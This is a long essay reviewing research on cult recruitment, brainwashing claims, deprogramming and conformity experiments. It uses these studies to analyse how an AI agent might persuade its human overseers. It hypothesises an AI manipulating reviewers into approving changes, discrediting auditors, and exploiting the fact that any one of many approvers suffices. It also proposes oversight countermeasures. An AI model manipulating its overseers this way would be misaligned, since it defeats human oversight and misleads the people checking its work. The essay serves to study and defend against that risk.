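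Public alarm grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a survey of Washington, DC, residents taken two months later that covered several religious movements, including an invented one. One in ten respondents claimed to have heard of the invented movement, and more than a quarter had an unfavorable view of it. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions* (Richardson, 1993) cites a Nevada survey in which 30 percent agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone join a religious cult.

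Most recruits could walk away, unlike prisoners in China and Korea. Recruiters therefore had to rely on argument, friendliness and company, as an AI persuader would. Researchers could also count how many people refused.

### Two studies of Unification Church workshops

Barker, who taught at the London School of Economics, first met members of the Unification Church when it invited her to a conference on science and values. One of them later offered her access for a study. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) explains that agreeing on terms took about two years because she wanted independent funding and a complete list of British members from which to draw a random sample. She lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time, and most of her interviews lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups. The data catalog BRIN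 lists responses from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

Her most important evidence on recruitment came from following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. The forum essay *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* reproduces a breakdown from one of her later books, in which some 90 percent had no further involvement, 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later. A 1984 Spectator review of her first book gives 10 percent for those who joined for more than a week, but it also reports that about 4 percent were full-time members after two years.

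The recruiters worked hard for these results. According to The Spectator, they never left guests alone and showered them with flattering attention. In Liverpool someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

At about the same time, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 workshop guests in the United States. He gave them psychological questionnaires and recorded how far each went through a series of progressively longer workshops. After the first two days, 71 percent left. Eventually 9 percent joined, which is close to Barker's figure.

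The joiners in Barker's study tended to be idealistic young people. Galanter found that people who left early felt less drawn to the group and its beliefs than those who continued. Among those who continued, those who joined had weaker ties to outsiders than those who dropped out late. This would fit Schein's view that prisoners lost their judgment when they lost the people they could check it against. But only about nine of the 104 people Galanter studied joined, too few to establish what makes someone join.

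Neither study can isolate the effect of the workshop, because the guests had chosen to attend and there was no randomly assigned control group. Some of those who joined may have been looking for a group like this one, while others might never have considered it without the workshop.

In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes a three-day workshop in Northern California that she attended under an assumed identity and with no interest in joining. She expected brainwashing techniques but encountered none. She found, however, that the members had influenced her through subtle and powerful forms of socialization, even though she had arrived on her guard and knew what the group wanted from her. Hers is only one person's account, but it suggests that a person prepared to resist crude techniques can still be influenced by friendly company.

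### The case against brainwashing

Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Her counts are strong evidence against what Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, call the extrinsic model, in which outside forces overwhelm a passive victim whose earlier wishes and beliefs hardly matter. If that model were right, most guests should have joined. Her counts don't rule out a weaker claim, because a method that fails with 90 percent of people could still have a powerful effect on a few.

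Sceptics also pointed to high turnover. Most people who joined after the workshops Barker studied left of their own accord within two years. She estimated that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the Unification Church in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there. She later found that a large majority of the first cohort of children raised in the movement had also left. They had heard its message for longer than any workshop guest, so their departure is good evidence against a permanent hold, though it is less informative about the converts who stayed.

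Richardson and other sceptics thought that ordinary motives explained well enough why people joined, so there was no need to suppose that a special technique had captured them. Many recruits were already looking for a different way of life, and psychological tests found little difference between members and the general population. Richardson also cites studies in which members reported less distress and gave up illegal drugs.

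Ordinary motives are so common that this explanation doesn't show why some people join and others don't. Barker herself made fun of a report that listed nine reasons for joining, including a search for adventure, rebellion against parents and dead-end jobs. She wrote that someone who read enough of these accounts might wonder why not all young adults were members. Many of the guests who went home presumably had the same motives. A persuader can also exploit an ordinary motive, as a swindler does when he offers an investment to someone who wants to be rich.

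The groups generally used no physical force on recruits, and sceptics considered this decisive against the claim of brainwashing. Schein himself had called the coercive element "paramount". Guests at a workshop could leave, and most did. That freedom is a good reason not to treat a weekend retreat as a prison camp, but it does not show that the influence was weak. The AI agent in the coin-flip trial used no force either, yet the analysts usually chose the option it favored.

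Freedom to leave also protects people less when they do not know what they are deciding about. Galanter later wrote that, by members' own accounts, the church brought in about half its recruits by deception in the early 1970s. In the San Francisco area, its recruiters generally concealed what they were doing. At a workshop he observed, leaders discouraged conversation about anything outside the set themes, and the small groups included enough church members to control the discussion. Guests could go home whenever they liked, but they might not learn which organization had invited them until they had made friends there.

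Finally, sceptics objected to how their opponents used the research on prisoners. Lifton and Schein had found little lasting conversion, even among people in chains. Dick Anthony, a psychologist who wrote many of the legal arguments against the brainwashing theory, counted only two of Lifton's 40 subjects and one or two of Schein's 15 who expressed sympathy for Communism after their release. He added that anyone influenced at all had been predisposed to it. He was right that these studies could not support a claim of irresistible mind control, but they do not show that friendlier methods would work less well. The prisoners who changed most had first come to trust their cellmates, whereas workshop guests met people who seemed friendly from the first hour.

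### The case for a hold on members

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with Schein, became the best-known defender of the brainwashing theory. She argued that the groups had replaced physical coercion with social and psychological pressure, which could be more effective than force. Melton, in *Brainwashing and the Cults*, his introduction to an anthology he edited with fellow sceptic Massimo Introvigne, accuses her of making much stronger claims in court than in print. Her articles described groups that constrained their members' attention and relationships, but by Melton's account she testified that they overpowered their members' free will.

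Singer based her views largely on former members who had come to her for help. Most of them had been through deprogramming, in which someone tries to argue a member out of a group, often while the member is confined. Barker notes that former members who left on their own initiative usually condemned their groups much less. The accounts of Singer's patients could show that some people had suffered, but not how common this was or whether the group had caused all of it.

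Other defenders thought Barker's figure of 4 percent was remarkably high. They compared it with the evangelist Billy Graham's crusades, where about 1 percent of the audience came forward and then went home to their usual jobs. After what might have been a single weekend, the Unification Church had turned nearly 4 percent of its guests into members who were still there two years later.

This comparison uses two very different audiences. People might attend a Graham crusade out of curiosity, but workshop guests had agreed to spend at least two days with the group, and many less interested people had dropped out before that stage. Barker calculated that of everyone who had visited one of the church's centers in 1979, at least 999 in 1,000 had resisted it by the mid-1980s. By that measure the church did much worse than Graham, although it asked for far more. The rate at which guests joined after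 a workshop is evidence about people willing to give a persuader a weekend, not about everyone a persuader might approach.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki changed the argument by dropping the claim that brainwashing explains recruitment. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presents brainwashing as one of several things that can make a religious community hard to leave. Zablocki (2005) reprints the full theory, and none of its twelve hypotheses is about how groups obtain members. He assumes that an attractive leader can always find recruits and asks what happens to some of them later.

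In Zablocki's account, the group first strips away the member's old convictions and relationships. The member then begins to imitate the group and rely on it for beliefs and comfort, and finally has an experience like death and rebirth, after which the new convictions feel like his own. Throughout, the group alternates between attack and kindness and demands repeated confessions, much as happened in the prison cells Schein described. A member who completes the process becomes what Zablocki calls a deployable agent, someone who keeps obeying when nobody is watching, so the group can spend less on surveillance. Zablocki predicts that a group will find brainwashing worthwhile only if these savings exceed the cost of the program.

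His central idea is the exit cost, which is what a person thinks they would lose by leaving. He suggests measuring it by the smallest bribe that would persuade them to go. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has a lower exit cost than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. He acknowledges that exit costs in these groups are mostly emotional and spiritual, which makes them harder to measure. A member whose exit costs are high enough may do almost anything to avoid expulsion.

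This version fits Barker's counts, since a group could fail to attract most guests and still have a strong hold on some members. But great difficulty in leaving does not prove manipulation. A contented nun or a happily married man might also refuse a million dollars to leave. To tell manipulation from a valued attachment, a researcher would need to know what the person wanted before joining, what the group did, and whether the person now does, even when unobserved, things they would once have found repugnant. Few studies have followed people long enough to find out.

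Two other defenders described how a group might keep its hold on members. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, summarize the work of Janja Lalich, a sociologist who spent years in a left-wing political group. Lalich calls the member's situation "bounded choice", meaning that members still make decisions and are responsible for them, but within limits set by the group. She thinks that groups do not typically use brainwashing during recruitment. Stephen Kent applied the term "brainwashing" to the Rehabilitation Project Force, a program in the Church of Scientology. He reserved it for programs that combine forcible confinement and physical coercion with forced confessions, humiliation and intense study of doctrine. If he is right about the program, it was closer to a Chinese prison than to a weekend workshop, so it is weak evidence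 about persuasion without force.

Much of the evidence that these groups have a hold on their members comes from people who have left, whom sceptics suspect of blaming the group for decisions they regret. Zablocki compared the answers of 105 former and 176 current members of religious communities and found that the former members' answers were no less consistent. This helps answer the charge that former members are uniquely unreliable, but consistent accounts can still be mistaken.

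Defenders make a stronger point when they say that averages hide the people most affected. Barker came to accept something like this after interviewing a convicted terrorist whom a group had prepared to become a suicide bomber. She concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an almost irresistible and irreversible degree, and she thought similar processes might operate in some closed communities. The case does not contradict Barker's workshop counts, because very few people in the workshops were subject to anything so intense. But it does mean that the counts cannot set an upper limit on what a group can do to a particular person.

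Both camps also had interests in the outcome. The Unification Church paid for academic conferences, and Barker defended scholars who attended them. Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba. Singer earned much of her income from court cases, and Lalich had been a member of a group of the kind she studied. Barker's counts are the most dependable evidence in the dispute partly because both camps use them and disagree only about how to interpret them.

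### What psychologists and judges decided

In 1983 the American Psychological Association formed a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion, chaired by Singer. Before the task force finished, two former members of the Unification Church sued the church, claiming that it had recruited them by deception and brainwashed them. The association joined a brief to the court arguing that brainwashing had no scientific backing. Singer's supporters objected that the association should not take a position before its own task force had reported, and the association withdrew its name from the brief.

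In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility rejected the task force's report. Four reviewers had found serious deficiencies, and the board wrote that the report lacked "scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach". Melton treats the decision as part of a scholarly consensus against Singer's theory. But in the memorandum he reprints, the board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so the rejection left open whether groups can exert unusual control over their members.

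Courts had not been consistent either. Anthony and Robbins note that the California Supreme Court appeared in 1988 to accept that brainwashing exists and is remarkably effective. Two years later a federal court took a different view in *United States v. Fishman*. Stephen Fishman, a former Scientologist charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity, claiming that the church had brainwashed him. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe were to testify for him.

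The government relied on Anthony's argument that Singer and Ofshe had misrepresented Lifton and Schein. It also had a statement from the psychologist Perry London, who had searched fifteen years of literature in 1,400 journals and found no empirical studies that supported Singer and Ofshe's theory. The judge excluded Singer and Ofshe's testimony because their theories were "not sufficiently established to be admitted as evidence in federal law courts".

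That ruling concerned what a jury could hear in a criminal trial. The court did not find that persuasion in such groups is weak or that it leaves members' judgment intact. London's search shows that the defenders had not done the necessary research, not that the research would have gone against them. Kent and Lindquist also point out that the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still gives brainwashing as an example of the coercive persuasion that can disturb a person's identity.

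### Judgment before and after joining

The workshop studies give the clearest evidence so far that people often resist a persuader they have just met. Guests heard the church's case for days from people who were kind to them and seldom left them alone, and about nine in ten still refused to join. This is encouraging, but the size of the request probably helped, since guests could see that joining would mean giving up a job and perhaps a family. An overseer gets much less warning when an AI agent asks for approval of one small change.

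Guests could also go home and tell someone about the weekend. Members found it much harder to talk about their doubts. Barker writes that they saw outsiders as satanic, while fellow members might feel obliged to report those doubts to the leaders. She belonged to neither side, so members could have conversations with her that they could hardly have with anyone else. They were free to leave the building, but, like Schein's prisoners, they had almost no independent person to check their beliefs with.

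Members also had to judge claims that no ordinary test could settle, such as whether Moon was the Messiah. The people best placed to tell a convert whether he was living well were friends who had made the same sacrifices. If he concluded that they were wrong, he might lose his home, his work and most of his friends at once, so he had a reason to avoid that conclusion whether or not the evidence supported it.

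More than half of those who joined after Barker's workshops left within two years. Their judgment may have weakened after they joined, but they had not lost it. The evidence that it weakened is poorer than the evidence that guests refused at first contact. Barker could count the guests who went home, but no one has measured how accurately the same people judged a claim before and after joining.

An engineer who reviews an AI agent's code starts out like a guest of a high-control group, but after a year she may in some respects be more like a member. Her team may have learned most of what it knows about the software from the agent, and her employer may have reorganized its work around the agent. If switching it off would delay every project in the company, she has a reason to hope that any doubts about it are mistaken, even if it never punishes her for doubting.

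### Scientists in Aum Shinrikyo

Technical training is not reliable protection against recruitment, as the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, led by Shoko Asahara, shows. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, played the leading part in making the gas. The five men who released it included Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, and Toru Toyoda and Kenichi Hirose, who both had postgraduate training in physics.

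The scientists kept at least some of their technical judgment. Tsuchiya could tell whether a reaction had worked, because the result did not depend on what Asahara wanted. But he could not use chemistry to test whether Asahara had spiritual authority, or whether killing could benefit the victim's soul, as Asahara taught. Scientists had no better way to check those claims than anyone else in the group.

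The scientists also tolerated claims that they could have tested. Aum had its followers wear caps fitted with electrodes that were supposed to bring their brain waves into line with Asahara's. The scientists had the training to design a proper experiment, but the group treated the caps as a religious practice, and skill at testing claims is of little use to people who do not think of a claim as something to test.

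This case can't show that scientific training doesn't protect people, because nobody knows how many scientists heard Asahara's message and rejected it. Scientists may have rejected it more often than other people did, but the few who accepted it were enough to give Aum its chemical weapons.

### When one convert is enough

A new religion that converts 4 percent of its guests will grow slowly, if at all. A persuader that needs only one person to approve something is in a much better position. Suppose a company has fifty overseers, any of whom can approve a change alone, and an AI system has a 4 percent chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all fifty refuse is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 percent. The chance that at least one agrees is therefore

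1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

On average, two of the fifty would agree, so the company could expect to fail even with overseers who are right 96 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on which of Barker's figures one uses.

| Group that Barker counted | Rate | Chance of at least one among 50 independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop guests who joined for more than a week | 8% | 98% |
| Workshop guests who were members two years later | just under 4% | about 87% |
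| Visitors to a center who were members by the mid-1980s | at most 0.1% | at most 5% |

None of these figures is an estimate of how often an AI system would succeed. Joining a religion is a much larger step than approving a software change, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because overseers are not looking for a new way of life and their job is to refuse bad proposals. The persuader might need an overseer's agreement for only a few minutes, in which case counting only conversions that last two years would miss shorter agreements that matter.

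The calculation assumes that the overseers decide independently. If they talked to one another, the first to become suspicious could warn the other 49, and the persuader's chance of success would fall. If all 50 were so alike that they would either all agree or all refuse, the chance would be only 4 percent. Differences between people help a persuader that can try everyone. If 48 of the 50 would never agree and two certainly would, the average chance of agreement would still be 4 percent, but the persuader would succeed every time.

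Requiring two approvals helps more when the company chooses the reviewers than when the AI system does. If the system can approach all fifty and needs approval from any two, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting it. If the company picks two at random and accepts no substitutes, the chance that both approve is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 percent. That figure also assumes that the reviewers judge independently, and two who have read only the AI system's account of the change may make the same mistake.

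## How members left high-control groups, with and without deprogramming

Most people who joined the Unification Church after the workshops Barker studied left on their own within two years, but few parents in the 1970s knew how common this was. Many thought their son or daughter had lost the ability to leave, and some hired deprogrammers to get them out, by force if necessary. The deprogrammers were a second set of persuaders, who argued that the group had taken control of the member's mind. Former members describe the group differently depending on how they left, so their accounts are evidence of how well people can judge whether someone has manipulated them.

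### What deprogrammers did

Ted Patrick, who handled community relations for Governor Ronald Reagan of California, coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971. He had become interested in new religions when members of the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how the method developed. Szimhart, a former deprogrammer, estimated that he had worked on more than 300 cases, perhaps fewer than 10 percent of which began with a forcible seizure.

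In a forcible deprogramming, the parents or their helpers grabbed the member, drove them to a place prepared in advance, and did not let them leave. The deprogrammers, many of whom were former members, then talked to the member for days. They disputed what the group taught, supplied information it had withheld, and encouraged the member to talk about life before joining. They also interrupted habits such as chanting, which they regarded as self-hypnosis. They looked for a sign that the member had given up the group, and some expected this sign to come suddenly.

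According to *Deprogramming The New Exorcism* (Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall, 1977), deprogrammers assumed that members had converted because of deception, drugs, hypnosis, or techniques that wore down normal resistance. They therefore treated a member's defense of the group only as evidence of how well the programming had worked.

Many deprogramming sessions were calmer than their reputation suggests. Steve Dubrow-Eichel studied the five-day deprogramming of a member of the Hare Krishna movement, a Hindu devotional group. He found brief coercion at the start and was surprised at how rarely the deprogrammers confronted the man afterwards. Kent and Szimhart think this pattern was common but acknowledge that nobody has figures.

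The groups prepared their members for deprogramming attempts. Michael Langone, a psychologist who worked for an organization critical of cults, recalls hearing from former Unification Church members that they had been told to injure themselves if deprogrammers seized them (Langone, 2005). They would then go to a hospital, where other members could rescue them. A fake deprogramming manual that circulated in several countries in 1976 and 1977 recommended starving prisoners, keeping them awake and having sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union received it as a genuine document. Kent and Szimhart cite evidence linking it to the Church of Scientology.

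A member who expected persecution could take being kidnapped for deprogramming as proof that the group was right about its enemies. Some people returned from a failed deprogramming more committed than before. An AI system could get a similar effect with less extreme claims than invented atrocities. If it had told an engineer for months that security auditors were careless and always exaggerated, she might discount an auditor's warning before checking it.

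### From force to voluntary counselling

In the mid-1970s, American judges often granted parents temporary legal power over an adult child, called a conservatorship, so that deprogrammers could work without breaking the law. A California appeals court threw out several of these orders in *Katz v. Superior Court* in 1977, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Parents who went ahead without an order risked kidnapping charges and lawsuits.

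A lawsuit also ruined the Cult Awareness Network, an organization that supported worried families. One of its volunteers had given a mother the name of a deprogrammer, Rick Ross, whose team tried and failed to deprogram her adult son, Jason Scott, in 1991. Scott sued, and the jury's verdict against the network bankrupted it. By the mid-1990s, forcible deprogramming of adults had nearly ended in North America.

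Exit counselling, which is voluntary, replaced forcible deprogramming. Some counsellors had always worked this way, and others had found that they often did just as well without force. The counsellor first teaches the family about the group, often for two days or more. The family then asks the member to join a conversation that may last three or four days. A former member of the same group often joins the team, partly to show that people who leave do not come to harm. The member can end the discussion at any time, and the team accepts the decision.

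Exit counselling differed less from deprogramming than the new name suggested. Some counsellors arrived unannounced or arranged a "casual" meeting without saying who they were, and some held sessions in remote cabins that were hard to leave. These members had more freedom than someone locked in a motel room, but they did not always know at first who was trying to persuade them, or of what.

### Counting the people who left

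Deprogrammers usually claimed success rates of 75 to 85 percent. In 1982, Langone printed a questionnaire in a newspaper that went to about 1,500 parents of cult members, and 94 replied. They reported 62 forcible deprogrammings, which took 8.5 days on average. In 39 cases (63 percent), the member left the group. The other 23 went back, but 6 of them later left voluntarily. If the deprogrammers get credit for those six, which is generous, their success rate was 73 percent (45 of 62).

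Other counts were close to Langone's first figure. An informal tally in Montreal found that 15 of 23 people stayed out after deprogramming. The sociologist David Bromley, who studied deprogrammings of Unification Church members, found that about 60 percent left.

Many members also left without help. *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* (Anthony, 1980–81) cites an estimate that 75 percent of new Unification Church converts left voluntarily within a year. The sociologist James Beckford found about the same share in Britain. Parents who paid for a deprogramming might therefore have done as well to wait.

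But if members left at a constant rate that added up to 75 percent over a year, only about 3 percent would leave in any given 8.5 days. Even if parents tended to act when a child was already wavering, chance timing is unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 63 percent. Deprogramming probably got many people out sooner, but it is much less certain that it increased the number who eventually left.

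How to interpret deprogramming's success rate depends on how long members had belonged when the deprogrammers took them. New recruits were the most likely to leave anyway, so quick action by parents would have made deprogramming look more effective than it was. If parents waited for years, deprogrammers had the harder task of getting people to leave who had stayed while most of their fellow recruits left. The children in the survey who had left had belonged for 28 months on average, but this figure combines those who left after deprogramming with those who left unaided.

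Parents also did not choose at random whom to deprogram. They had to know where their child was and be able to pay, and they may have acted only when the group seemed especially dangerous. The 94 who replied were about 6 percent of the parents who received the newspaper. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings had led to lawsuits, a proportion Langone himself thought far too high to be typical.

A person who agrees with a captor after a week may also be complying without being convinced. Some of the 23 who went back may have pretended to be convinced to get away, as prisoners in China sometimes confessed and then retracted their confessions once they were free. Those who stayed out of the group changed their behavior, but this does not show that they had become better at judging claims.

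### Why people left without help

Wright (1984), in *Post-involvement attitudes of voluntary defectors from controversial new religious movements*, conducted long interviews with 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God on their own. He found many of them through posters and newspaper advertisements around universities in the northeastern United States.

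He identified four main reasons for leaving. Some members regained contact with the outside world after a period of isolation. Others formed a close relationship with one person, which competed with their loyalty to the group. Some saw that the group was not transforming the world as it had promised, and others saw that its conduct did not match its ideals, for example when leaders broke their own rules.

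Most of these reasons involve something a member saw or experienced rather than an opponent's argument. A member who sees a prophecy fail or a leader break a rule has evidence against the group's claims without having to win a debate with its leaders. Members with outside contact or a private relationship also had someone to compare impressions with, which Schein's prisoners had lacked. Beckford found a similar pattern in interviews with former British members of the Unification Church. They tended to leave because of exhaustion, poor living conditions, harsh treatment or guilt, and less because they had changed their minds about doctrine. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left impulsively after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness.

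These accounts are still people's own explanations, given afterwards. Barker notes that most people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time. A former member who remembers a leader's hypocrisy as the turning point may have noticed the same hypocrisy a year earlier and stayed. To find out how much such observations matter, a researcher would have to record what members saw while they belonged, then follow both those who left and those who stayed.

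Wright also asked how his participants felt about their time in the group. Sixty-seven percent chose "wiser for the experience", 9 percent chose "duped/brainwashed", and 7 percent chose "angry". He concluded that 91 percent regarded their participation as entirely voluntary. The question can't support so strong a conclusion, because participants had to pick one answer and a person can feel wiser from having been duped. Wright noted that a few used "wiser" to salvage something from what they considered a mistake. But his interviews contained almost no accusations of brainwashing, which is better evidence for his conclusion than the multiple-choice answers.

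### Two groups of former members

Former members who had been deprogrammed described their past differently from those who had not. The psychologist Trudy Solomon found in her 1978 dissertation that they were less ready to accept responsibility for their conversion than former members who had received psychotherapy. She later argued that the anti-cult movement gave former members a new set of people whose opinions shaped their own, whether they had sought the movement out or had it forced on them. Lewis (1986) observed in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* that the main evidence for the popular image of cults had come from deprogrammed members. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis (2014) reports a high correlation in his surveys between exposure to the movement's teaching and negative, stereotyped attitudes.

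In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979) interviewed and tested 50 current and former members. They compared members who feared deprogramming, members who had returned after it, people who had left because of it, and people who had left without it. These groups differed in how they saw deprogramming, but also in how long they had belonged, so the deprogramming may not explain their different views. All 50 had contacted the researchers about the issue, and many current members hoped the results would help them in court.

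Two large surveys show how much results can depend on which former members take part. The writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman ran one with colleagues, and Langone ran the other some years later and then compared the two. The researchers found participants through similar chains of contacts in both surveys, but Conway and Siegelman's participants had closer ties to the parents' organizations.

| | Conway, Siegelman and colleagues | Langone |
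|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | 301 |
| Groups they had belonged to | 48 | 101 |
| Had gone through deprogramming | 70% | 13% |
| Had belonged to the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Many parents believed that cults captured the young and that deprogrammers freed them, an easy conclusion for someone who met only people like those in the earlier survey. *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement* (2013), an insiders' history that Langone helped to write, describes the reasoning as circular. When deprogrammed members said they were grateful for their release from brainwashing, activists took this as proof that brainwashing explained why they had joined. In the late 1970s, Langone told a meeting of parents that a third of about 60 former Unification Church members had simply walked out,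 and several objected that "nobody leaves a cult unless he is deprogrammed."

But Langone's own survey shows that people also condemn their groups without being deprogrammed. *Research on Destructive Cults* (Langone, 1993) reports that 88 percent of participants considered their group harmful or very harmful, although 60 percent had left without any intervention and the group had expelled another 9 percent. Most of Wright's participants had left in a similar way, yet few described themselves as duped. The two results are compatible, since a group can do harm without brainwashing anyone, and the researchers asked different questions of people from different groups. Langone's participants had also come into contact with critics of cults, so some may have learned to see their past as those critics did.

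### Whether deprogramming revealed the manipulation or supplied the story

Langone argues that contact with critics helped former members understand what had happened. A recruit might learn that the friendly strangers had followed a plan, or that other recruits had received the same compliments. He adds that the people cults had harmed most would be the most likely to seek help from critics. Former members who had no counselling might stay too confused to recognize what was wrong, or might emphasize the good parts to save face.

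These are good objections to treating a correlation as proof that critics had planted the accusations. Some apply less well to forcible deprogramming, because people abducted by deprogrammers did not seek their help. The argument about saving face applies to both favorable and hostile accounts, since former members can make a bad decision less embarrassing by saying either "I learned a lot" or "they controlled my mind".

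Anthony thought that deprogrammers gave former members a false explanation by blaming everything on the group's techniques. In his view, this kept them from understanding why they had wanted to join and left them vulnerable to another authoritarian group. He thought that some then joined the campaign against cults, which he considered similar in many ways to the group they had left. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (Galanter, 1983) gives this some support. Most of the 66 former members in the study remained notably loyal to the church and its beliefs, but those who had gone through deprogramming had more negative views and had themselves coerced other members to leave, which gave them a strong reason to keep believing that those members needed rescuing.

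The surveys do not show which explanation is right, because deprogrammed people would talk more about mind control in either case. Both explanations may also be true of the same person. A deprogrammer could tell a recruit that the group had hidden its name, which the recruit could check against an old invitation, and then add that the group had taken away the recruit's free will, which no document could settle. After finding that the first claim was true, the recruit might well accept the second on trust.

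Even trained observers can overlook social pressure in a group they join. The sociologist Robert Balch joined a UFO group to study it and afterwards gave talks that emphasized how voluntary membership was, partly to correct sensational press reports. After interviewing former members and rereading his field notes, he decided that he had almost completely ignored the ways the group's leaders used social pressure. His notes were a more stable record than his memory, but the people he interviewed may also have influenced how he read them.

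A person's judgment that she was manipulated, or that she chose freely, is therefore as open to persuasion as any other, and it can change years after the events. So if an employer asks reviewers whether an AI agent is manipulating them, their answers are weak evidence. A reviewer may say no because the agent has thoroughly persuaded her, or yes because a worried colleague has just told her what to look for.

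Researchers can look for influence without asking people whether they feel it. Flavil Yeakley gave a personality test to 835 members of the Boston Church of Christ, a group that trained its members closely. They answered as they thought they would have before joining, as they felt at the time, and as they expected to in five years. Their answers converged on the personality type of the group's leader, while members of mainstream churches showed no such convergence. The "before" answers depended on memory, so the group may have changed how members remembered themselves as well as who they were. An employer could avoid that weakness by recording each reviewer's opinion of a proposal before the agent discusses it with them. If the opinions then kept moving towards the agent's, the employer would still have to find out whether the agent was right, but would not have to rely on the reviewers to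 notice the shift.

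## Laboratory experiments on perception, memory, choice and conviction

In a laboratory, psychologists can randomly assign people to pressure or no pressure and compare their answers with a known truth, which nobody could do in a prison camp or a religious commune. The pressure is mild and usually lasts less than an hour, but the experiments can isolate judgments that came under attack all at once in captivity and group life.

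### Judging what is in plain view

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked groups of men which of three lines matched a fourth. Only one man in each group was a real participant, and on certain trials the others, who worked for Asch, all gave the same wrong answer aloud before his turn. People who compare the lines alone almost never make a mistake, but Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8 percent of these trials. About a quarter of them never yielded, and a few yielded nearly every time.

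In the experiments reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch varied the size and unanimity of the group. A single opponent hardly changed anyone's answers. Two opponents produced errors on 13.6 percent of trials and three on 31.8 percent, while larger majorities added little. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their level under a unanimous group. A dissenter reduced errors even when his answer was further from the truth than the majority's. The effect of a dissenter supports Schein's view that unanimity gave the Chinese group cell much of its power.

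Errors also fell by about two thirds when participants wrote their answers privately, which suggests that many who yielded aloud did not believe what they said. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* criticizes this comparison because the participant who answers privately usually still hears everyone else answer publicly, and being treated differently from the group may itself change how people respond.

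The basic result has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25 percent. Their own experiment at the University of Bern placed each student among five confederates, people secretly working for the experimenter. The students gave wrong answers on 33 percent of the trials in which the confederates did. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication in which 59 percent of participants conformed at least once.

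Franzen and Mader paid a second group one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors fell to 25 percent. Higher stakes may not always help, though. In an earlier experiment they describe, money cut conformity by about half when an eyewitness task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. That study had only 90 participants across four conditions, but the pattern makes sense, because people who cannot see the answer have more reason to consult others when the stakes are higher.

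The Bern students then answered five political questions aloud, after confederates who all said yes or all said no.

| Who should have more power or freedom? | Students who said yes when the group said yes | Students who said yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
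| Companies | 46% | 8% |

On the political questions, the average gap between students pushed one way and students pushed the other was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader consider this strikingly close to the error rate for lines, but that rate measures how often people under pressure gave a wrong answer when nearly everyone can see the correct one. The political gap combines shifts in opposite directions, so the shift from a neutral starting point might be only half as large. The students also answered in public, and nobody asked them again later, so the experiment can't show how many changed their minds.

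Franzen and Mader found that intelligence and self-esteem did not reliably predict who yielded. Of the personality traits they measured, only openness to experience was linked to resistance, and they want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. An employer would therefore have little basis for using a personality test to choose resistant overseers.

### Remembering what one did

In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996), students typed letters at a slow or fast pace after a warning not to press a particular key. The computer then stopped working, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All were innocent and at first denied it. For half of them, a confederate said she had seen them do it.

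About a third of the students who typed slowly and faced no witness signed a confession, and none of them seemed to believe it. Everyone who typed fast and faced the false witness signed. About two thirds of this group also told a stranger outside the room that they had caused the problem, and about a third invented details of how it happened. The conversation with the stranger was a good way to separate belief from compliance, because the students did not know the stranger was part of the experiment. But it is easy to press a wrong key without noticing, and the students had little evidence of their own to weigh against the witness's claim.

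*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work on what makes innocent people confess. In a meta-analysis it cites, "minimization" (offering excuses or playing down how serious an act was) multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.6 compared with direct questioning. The promise of later evidence can also lead innocent people to confess. Someone who hears that investigators will check a recording may find it easier to confess now, assuming the recording will clear them. An overseer might similarly approve a doubtful change if an AI agent tells her that an audit will catch any problem.

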